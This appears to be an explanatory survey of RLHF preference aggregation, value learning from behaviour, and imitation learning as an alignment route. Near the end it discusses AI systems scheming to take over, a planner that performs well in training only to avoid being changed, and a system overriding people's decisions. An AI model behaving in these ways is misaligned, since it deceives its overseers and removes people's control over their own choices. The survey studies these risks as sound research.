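A model trained on a reward that exactly reproduces a 60/40 split may not answer 60/40 itself. In the optimum derived earlier for KL-penalised training, the odds between two answers equal their starting odds multiplied by exp(reward gap / β). A 60/40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, so the multiplier is 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the two answers start out equally likely, tuning at a β of 1 gives 60/40, but at a β of 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the model answers X 98% of the time.

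Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's outputs. Unlike typicality bias, which exaggerates the starting model's habits, this effect exaggerates the majority preference among raters, so it would occur even if raters did not prefer familiar text.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call it preference collapse when tuning virtually ignores a minority's preferences. They emphasise a different part of the formula, the reference model's starting odds. If that model gives X 10% of the time and Y 90%, tuning at a β of 1 raises X only to 14%, even though most raters prefer X. In two small models, they found that the reference model's odds between two sampled answers were often extremely lopsided, while the reward model's were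 much more even. They suspect the lopsided odds come from differences in length, since each extra token makes an answer less probable.

Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its answers. Training then maximises

average reward − Σₓ Q(x) × log Q(x)

and the optimum gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). For two answers, this matches the raters' shares whatever the reference model did. Xiao and colleagues prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the result, no other penalty has this property.

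Slocum and colleagues later proposed a compromise with two separate settings. One, α, rewards entropy, and the other, β, keeps answers probable under the reference model. Setting them equal gives ordinary RLHF. The table shows how often the best possible model answers X when 60% of raters prefer it:

| Training | X starts at 50% | X starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty, β = 1 | 60% | 14% |
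| Ordinary penalty, β = 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
| Matching (Xiao and colleagues) | 60% | 60% |
| Separate settings, α = 1 and β = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |

In practice, exact matching can make a model produce gibberish. Most of the astronomically many possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and without a reference model, only a low reward makes them less likely. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity (lower for more predictable text) was 2,344 with matching and about 7 with ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply matching only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and keep the usual penalty elsewhere. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, this cut the KL divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57, which is still far from a match. The answers also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average.

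Slocum and colleagues also found that their method worked best between ordinary tuning and proportional shares, because quality fell as the entropy bonus grew.

Matching also copies the reward, which may not describe the raters' preferences accurately. In the example with three answers, a model that matched the fitted rewards would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, even though 60 people like A best and nobody likes C best.

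### Disagreement or error?

If the 40 people who chose Y were mistaken, enlarging the majority would improve the model, just as a low temperature helps a chess model avoid the blunders of the players it learned from. Slocum and colleagues say that much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF may be random noise, and Xiao and colleagues want a model to match the split in people's preferences only on questions without a single correct answer.

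In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters hold a preference before combining their judgements. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot. In two datasets, the researchers found that the resulting inconsistency leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

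But a method that removes unreliable raters can also remove people with minority tastes. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the data and weights their judgements accordingly. Applied to judgements from 227 people, it raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on a standard chatbot benchmark from 39.3% to 44.4%. It estimated that most raters were reliable and gave less weight to a sizeable minority. The higher win rate doesn't show whether those raters were careless or had unusual tastes.

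Keeping the disagreement in the training data has drawbacks too. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) compared ways of training classifiers to recognise sexist comments in Arabic. Training on the annotators' individual votes, or on the share who called a comment sexist, reliably brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgements in only five of 16 comparisons. Classifiers trained on the shares did better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones, and they marked more comments as contested than the annotators did.

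### Other ways to combine preferences

Return to the 60 people who gain 1 from X and the 40 who gain 10 from Y. If we knew these numbers, several rules would be possible:

| Rule | How often the model answers X | Gain for each of the 60 | Gain for each of the 40 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (Nash learning, or RLHF with a very small β) | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Proportional shares | 60% | 0.6 | 4 | 2.0 |
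| Make the worst-off group as well off as possible | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Highest average | 0% | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| A different answer for each group | for the 60 only | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

Protecting the worst-off group guarantees that nobody is ignored, but here it gives up most of the possible benefit. The rule also does not depend on group size, so the model would still answer X 91% of the time if only one person preferred it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats this rule as the extreme case of a milder one, which maximises the average benefit while guaranteeing each person or group a minimum. If each group had to gain at least 0.5, the model could split its answers evenly, for an average of 2.3.

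These calculations depend on how much people gain, which single comparisons don't reveal. Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Under some assumptions, asking each person for two comparisons is enough. The time people take to choose may also help.

People have a reason to exaggerate when asked directly how much they care, and even plain comparisons can reward lying. In the example with A, B and C, the 60 people who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. The Borda count of B would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that nobody has a reason to lie under random dictatorship, a rule that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The rule also produces the proportional 60/40 split. But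 it ignores how much people care, and it can't find a compromise such as B, which is everybody's first or second choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues keep more information about disagreement by learning a distribution of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgement gave the harmful answer a higher score for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring answers by the average of the learned distribution did no better, at 30% to 32%. Scoring them by a value near the bottom of the distribution lowered the figure to 13% in the better of the method's two versions, but reduced accuracy about helpfulness by two percentage points.

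Scoring an answer by the low end of the distribution in effect gives a veto to whoever objects most, which suits questions of safety better than taste. The distribution also shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who is on which side. Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative that learns a small set of rewards whose combined votes match the share of raters on each side. In the example with three answers, two rewards weighted 60% and 40% would reproduce everyone's ranking, but someone would still have to decide which reward to use for a particular user.

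If a chatbot knows something about its users, it can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to do this. For every group on a list fixed in advance, the method guarantees the same minimum distortion that ordinary Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. But the method can't protect a group that isn't on the list, and small groups need many more raters. Halpern and colleagues also mention that personalised answers could reinforce what users already believe.

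### Pluralistic alignment

The rules so far mostly determine which answer wins, or how often. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, distinguishes three goals for how a model should handle the disagreement itself. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as a chosen population.

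Researchers have studied Overton pluralism much less than steerable or distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of 29 papers, counts 4 on Overton pluralism, 16 on steerable pluralism and 18 on distributional pluralism, with some papers counted more than once.

Presenting all the reasonable answers means that no reasonable view is left out by chance, but it hides how many people hold each view, and somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. It also suits post-trained models, which are much better at describing a range of answers than at sampling from it. Steering gives users the perspective they ask for, but risks producing the caricatures found in persona prompting. Matching a population preserves its proportions, but each user sees only one answer, which may be a rare view or a common mistake.

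Some decisions require a single answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to choices such as who should receive a donated kidney. A chatbot can explain the case for each patient, but a program that allocates the kidney has to pick one.

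## What does each outcome imply for learning human values?

Value learning means inferring what people want, or what they should want, from what they do and say. What people want can differ from what they should want. A smoker may buy cigarettes every day and still wish to quit, so a system that learned only from the purchases would keep supplying them. A copy of human behaviour is the obvious evidence for what people value, but it isn't conclusive, and copies of the average human, the best human and a caricature can each cause different errors.

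### Disagreement and error in a faithful copy

Suppose a town asks 100 residents whether to build a flood barrier, and 60 say yes and 40 say no. The 40 may care more about their view of the river than about floods, in which case the town has a conflict of values to settle. Or all 100 may care most about avoiding floods, but the 40 wrongly believe that the barrier would leak, in which case the town needs an engineer to explain the design. A model that copies the residents faithfully would answer yes 60% of the time in both cases, so we couldn't tell from its answers which one is true.

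Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes an "easy goal inference problem" in which a system has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The system must work out from the table roughly what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open. The table is enough to imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, the system must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate prediction doesn't identify them.

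### Why behaviour cannot separate values from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual name for inferring a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, from behaviour. Most methods assume that people choose the best action, or choose it with some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and confusion. An observer knows only the behaviour π and has to find a pair for which

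p(R) = π

Every reward function is compatible with the person's policy π, because a planner can output π whatever reward function it is given. So nothing the person does can rule out a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to a system that has to act without this information. Whatever the system does, under some possible reward function it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst case.

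Take someone who buys a $2 lottery ticket every week. The ticket has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000, so it returns $1 on average. All these explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses | What a helpful system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sensibly, but believing that the chance is one in 400 | Explain the odds |
| Money, and the fun of playing, worth over $1 a week | Sensibly, knowing the odds | Buy the ticket |
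| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly | Buy the ticket |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Anything at all |
| To lose money | By always picking what seems worst for that goal, believing that the chance is one in 400 | Take their money |

The last three rows look absurd, and Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, ought to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it:

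1. Any explanation of the behaviour can be run to produce the behaviour, so no explanation is much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
2. A few extra lines turn that program into the third row, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else. A few lines also produce the fourth row, with a reward of 0 for everything.
3. These explanations are therefore always among the simplest.
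4. Reversing both the reward function and the planner takes hardly any code either, so the fifth row is about as simple as the first.

In a later talk, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

The paper then conjectures that a sensible explanation is much more complex than these. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and one person's account of their values can change with the order of the questions. People's answers about what they want are therefore useful evidence, but they are also behaviour that has to be interpreted.

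Critics object that the same reasoning would stop physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions, since "these events happen" is also a law that fits every observation. They add that an account of what people want and how they go wrong could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate their behaviour. These points weaken the conjecture, but they do less to counter the reversed explanation, which predicts exactly the same behaviour as the sensible one. Either explanation works for prediction, but a system that acts on the reversed one will do the opposite of what the person wants.

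Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that value learning needs normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a mistake, and that observation cannot supply these assumptions. They connect this with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows only from statements about what is. People routinely agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share many such assumptions.

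### Supplying the missing assumptions

Economists have the same problem when they study choices over time. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), choices alone don't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience, but if we assume some of these, we may be able to infer the rest. For example, if we assume that a serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing, we can infer something about the player's beliefs from their choice of serves. This assumption is safe because nearly everyone agrees that the player is trying to win.

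A system can also learn what mistakes look like from examples where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with the reward each person was pursuing, so it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. The model came close to the highest possible score on an existing test with suboptimal behaviour, without any theory of why people err. But the method requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use, and somebody has to supply the correct rewards. This is easy for a robot reaching for an object, but nobody has a reliable list of what people want from their careers or governments.

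A wrong assumption about how people err can seriously distort the values inferred from their behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. They also cite a result showing that, when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

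How a person reaches a decision may show what they want when the decision itself doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that his hand is better than hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but Alice reasons from the cards in the first case and from Bob's behaviour in the second. Detecting that difference in a brain or neural network requires knowing what its internal signals stand for.

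An observer can also intervene and see what changes. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time, and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. To the user, the option then appears to succeed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of a user who perceives every outcome correctly and whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so an observer can't tell the two users apart by watching more choices.

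Confirmation bias is different because it grows with the user's belief. The observer can keep the user on one option and make it fail many times in a row. When free to choose again, an unbiased user will abandon the option, but a strongly biased user who started out confident enough in it will keep choosing it. The proof assumes that users otherwise learn ideally from what they perceive. The test reveals mistaken beliefs about how often something works, but not about whether it is worth having, and it requires deliberately giving someone bad outcomes.

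Some mistakes go away as people learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when people are still learning, some methods for inferring their preferences have guarantees, and that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

Even if a system correctly separates a person's values from their mistakes, it can score higher by taking over decisions it sees the person making badly. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their framework doesn't account for self-determination, so it can't be used to explain why this would be wrong.

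### Conventional values

A model that copies the most common answer would recommend building the flood barrier and never mention the view. On questions of etiquette this may be what people want, since visitors usually want to know the local custom. On questions that matter more to a minority, the model loses both the minority's opinion and any sign of how strongly they hold it. Preference tuning has the same problem.

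When answers are numbers, such as preferred tax rates, a model that copies their mean loses less information about minority views, because the mean shifts whenever the minority's answers change.

The most common answers may also fail to fit together. Suppose three groups of equal size consider whether chickens can suffer, whether it is wrong to eat animals that can suffer, and whether it is wrong to eat chickens:

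| | Chickens can suffer | Wrong to eat animals that can suffer | Wrong to eat chickens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second group | Yes | No | No |
| Third group | No | Yes | No |
| Most common answer | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but the model's answers affirm both premises and deny the conclusion. A system extending these values to a new case, such as farmed fish, would get different results depending on which answer it started from.

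### When does removing errors make sense for values?

In chess, a majority vote can remove players' slips because the rules fix what counts as a good move. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a vote on a yes-or-no question can be trusted in this way. His jury theorem has three conditions. One answer must be correct for everybody, each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors must be independent. If each of n voters is right with probability p, and n is odd, then

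P(majority right) = Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Chance that each voter is right | 1 voter | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |

The last row applies to shared prejudice. Suppose 80% of a society wrongly accepts slavery. A person picked at random has a 20% chance of being right about it, and the majority of a jury of 101 such people would almost never be right. A model that sharpened this society's writings would repeat the prejudice with even more certainty and treat the abolitionists' views as noise. More text from the same society wouldn't help, because people who learn their morals from the same families, schools and churches don't make independent mistakes.

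Copying the best moral judges instead of the majority would avoid this, but identifying them requires an existing standard for moral judgement. If that standard is agreement with current opinion, the model will end up copying the majority again.

Real disagreement violates the first condition. If 60 people want a quiet park and 40 want a playground, the 40 aren't making a mistake. But a jury whose members are each right 60% of the time would also split about 60/40, so a system that applied the formula here would become almost certain that the town should have a quiet park, when the split shows only that more people want one.

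Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral disagreement is more like the chess position or the park. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, so whole societies can be mistaken and removing moral errors makes sense. But even if realism is correct, people's judgements may not centre on the truth, because self-interest, upbringing or evolution could push nearly everyone the same way. Agreement between people who have little shared background and reached their views in different ways is better evidence of moral truth than the same view repeated in a million documents.

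Anti-realists deny that such independent moral truths exist, but most can still say that people make mistakes, because people get facts wrong, contradict themselves and break their own standards. On this view, the target is what a person or community would value after correcting these errors. Combining one person's answers from different days might then remove slips of attention, but doing the same across different people could replace some people's values with others'.

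Realists and anti-realists would both correct the belief that the flood barrier leaks. They may differ if residents still disagree about the view after learning the facts, since a realist can hold that one group is wrong, while an anti-realist will usually see a conflict that calls for a compromise or a vote. A developer can therefore justify removing factual errors without settling the philosophical question, but needs to answer it before treating the remaining disagreement as noise.

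### Exaggerated values

Caricature can make a weak tendency look like a firm conviction. Suppose 55% of a group supports a policy, but 98% of its simulated members do. Fitting rewards to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, as preference tuning does, gives a reward gap of ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 for the real people and ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.9 for the simulated ones. A system trained on the simulated choices would treat the group's preference as about 19 times as strong as the real choices suggest.

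If a model gives nearly all simulated members of one group the same answer and nearly all members of a rival group the opposite answer, the groups appear to have nothing in common. If the real groups split 55/45 and 45/55, the simulation hides the many people in each group who agree with the other group's majority, and knowing about them is useful to anyone looking for a compromise. The simulated answers may also be off topic, since models sometimes answer about a person's identity when the question was about something else.

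Treating agreement among simulated people as evidence of reliability makes the problem worse, because a hundred identical replies from one model reflect one set of learned associations. The same applies to an assistant's own moral answers, which can show more reluctance to act than people do. Finding out whether members of a group agree requires asking real members.

### Models that expect people to be rational

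A model can also misjudge people by expecting too much sense from them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked five models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as a certain $5 against an even chance of $10. They compared the predictions with what people chose and with a simple rational rule, which is to take the gamble with the higher average payoff. When the models reasoned step by step, the correlations were:

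| | With the rational rule | With people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

Some of this could come from asking the models to predict one person's choice, because the best single guess is whatever most people choose. But the results were similar when Liu and colleagues asked what share of people would choose each gamble, so the models were also wrong about how people choose. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were closer to what people do.

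A second experiment tested how models infer preferences from choices. The models saw pairs of choices among bags of candy and judged which showed a stronger liking for a certain candy. For example, choosing it over two other candies together is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices correlated at 0.95 with a rational model's ranking and at 0.97 with human participants' ranking. People also interpret others' choices as if they were rational, although their own often aren't. Human raters may therefore fail to notice when a model wrongly assumes that a choice was rational.

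A system with this assumption would conclude that the person buys the weekly lottery ticket because playing is fun, and it would buy more tickets. It can also get people's priorities backwards. Suppose the better of two pension plans is worth five times as much to someone as the better of two phones, but the person understands phones well and pensions hardly at all. If their choices about phones are ten times as sensitive to a difference in value as their choices about pensions, then under the Bradley–Terry model they could pick the better phone 73% of the time and the better pension 62% of the time. A system that assumes equal competence in both would infer that the choice of phone matters twice as much to them as the choice of pension.

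These models date from 2024. Psych-201, a large collection of psychology experiments from 2026, suggests that the problem persists in newer models, because post-training made predictions of people worse, most of all in reasoning tasks. It doesn't measure what models infer about preferences, so the candy experiment is worth repeating. Liu and colleagues suggest training one model to match people's behaviour and another to match their expectations. Value learning would need the first to interpret people's choices, but the second might still be better at talking with those people.

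### Imitation as a safer route

If inferring values is this hard, a system could skip it and do what a trusted person would do. Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry* calls such a system a copycat and, despite its title, offers a defence of it. A perfect copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. A user who is too clumsy to control a robot directly can get help from simpler AI systems while producing the training examples.

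The essay's main objection is about imitators that can't match the person. A human stacks blocks in three seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks them over in the other 5%. A robot can knock them over just as the human does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them, which the human never takes. The robot imitates the human best by failing every time, whether imitation is measured by how often it matches the human or by reverse KL. It matches 5% of the time if it always fails and never if it always stacks slowly. Reverse KL, where lower is better, is ln 20, or 3.0, for constant failure and infinite for any slow stacking.

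Language models may face similar choices. Where a scholar would give a reference, a model that can't recall it can either admit this, which published text seldom does, or produce something that looks like a reference. Robotics gives firmer support for the worry about imperfect imitators, because cloned policies can end up in situations their experts never faced and then behave in ways no expert did.

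One remedy is an imitator that asks the demonstrator what to do when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed one in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and asks for help with the leftover probability. Suppose one plausible model of the demonstrator gives a 60% chance of going left and a 40% chance of going right, and another gives the reverse. The imitator uses the lower figure for each action, so it goes left 40% of the time, goes right 40% of the time, and asks the remaining 20%. Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests quickly become rare. Like DAgger, the method needs a demonstrator who can answer.

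Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation more broadly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator should be hard to tell apart from a person. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be easy to identify. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion.

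Krueger points out in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that copying human decisions probably involves learning something like human planning, and that a model may learn it slightly wrong. For example, a person might plan only a few years ahead, and the model might learn the planning without the limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that human plans and optimal plans look very different, so a good learner would notice the limit in the data. Their reply is convincing if the data contain many decisions that the limit affects. If there are only a few, planners with and without the limit fit the data almost equally well, and the reply depends on the learner being as good as Cohen and Hutter assume.

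A network can predict people without being like them, just as an actress can play a drunk while sober. It might contain a planner with goals of its own, which predicts well during training only so that training leaves it unchanged. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a planner would have no reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training step. They add that another part of the network would already be working out what the person would do, and the planner would only approve the result, so training should replace the planner with something simpler. They grant that this last point is "not a knockdown argument".

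Experiments support part of the objection. Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of any rating, kept most of the information needed to find the best move even when it predicted a novice's blunder. So a good predictor can contain information that the person it imitates lacks. The finding is not evidence that the network has goals of its own, and chess positions are a poor way to test for them.

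A perfect imitation of a person also copies that person's flaws. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion of the idea, worries that people, and therefore their imitations, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Many people have abused power that was far less than total. The argument about extinction doesn't cover outcomes such as tyranny, which some people would choose if they could.

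Another doubt is whether imitation would be useful enough. In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* predicted that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive, because even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source. Chess models trained on weak players have since shown that a model can beat its source by leaving out random errors, though this advantage disappeared with stronger players. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor about people who don't exist yet, such as researchers with better tools, which would raise the limit to what any conceivable human could do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) instead proposes a cautious agent that pursues rewards and might outperform its human mentor, but the paper proves this only for a toy case.

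Developers have mostly gone beyond imitation by adding training on preferences and rewards, so the safety argument for imitators doesn't carry over to today's assistants. A KL penalty, which reduces a model's reward for departing from the imitator, is a weak safeguard. Suppose a perfect imitator would take a harmful action once in a million chances. A model that always takes it has a reverse KL of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.01, the penalty is only 0.14, so training favors the harmful action whenever it increases the reward by more than that. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, propose replacing the rule in their title with a more cautious one, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", but so far it is only theoretical.
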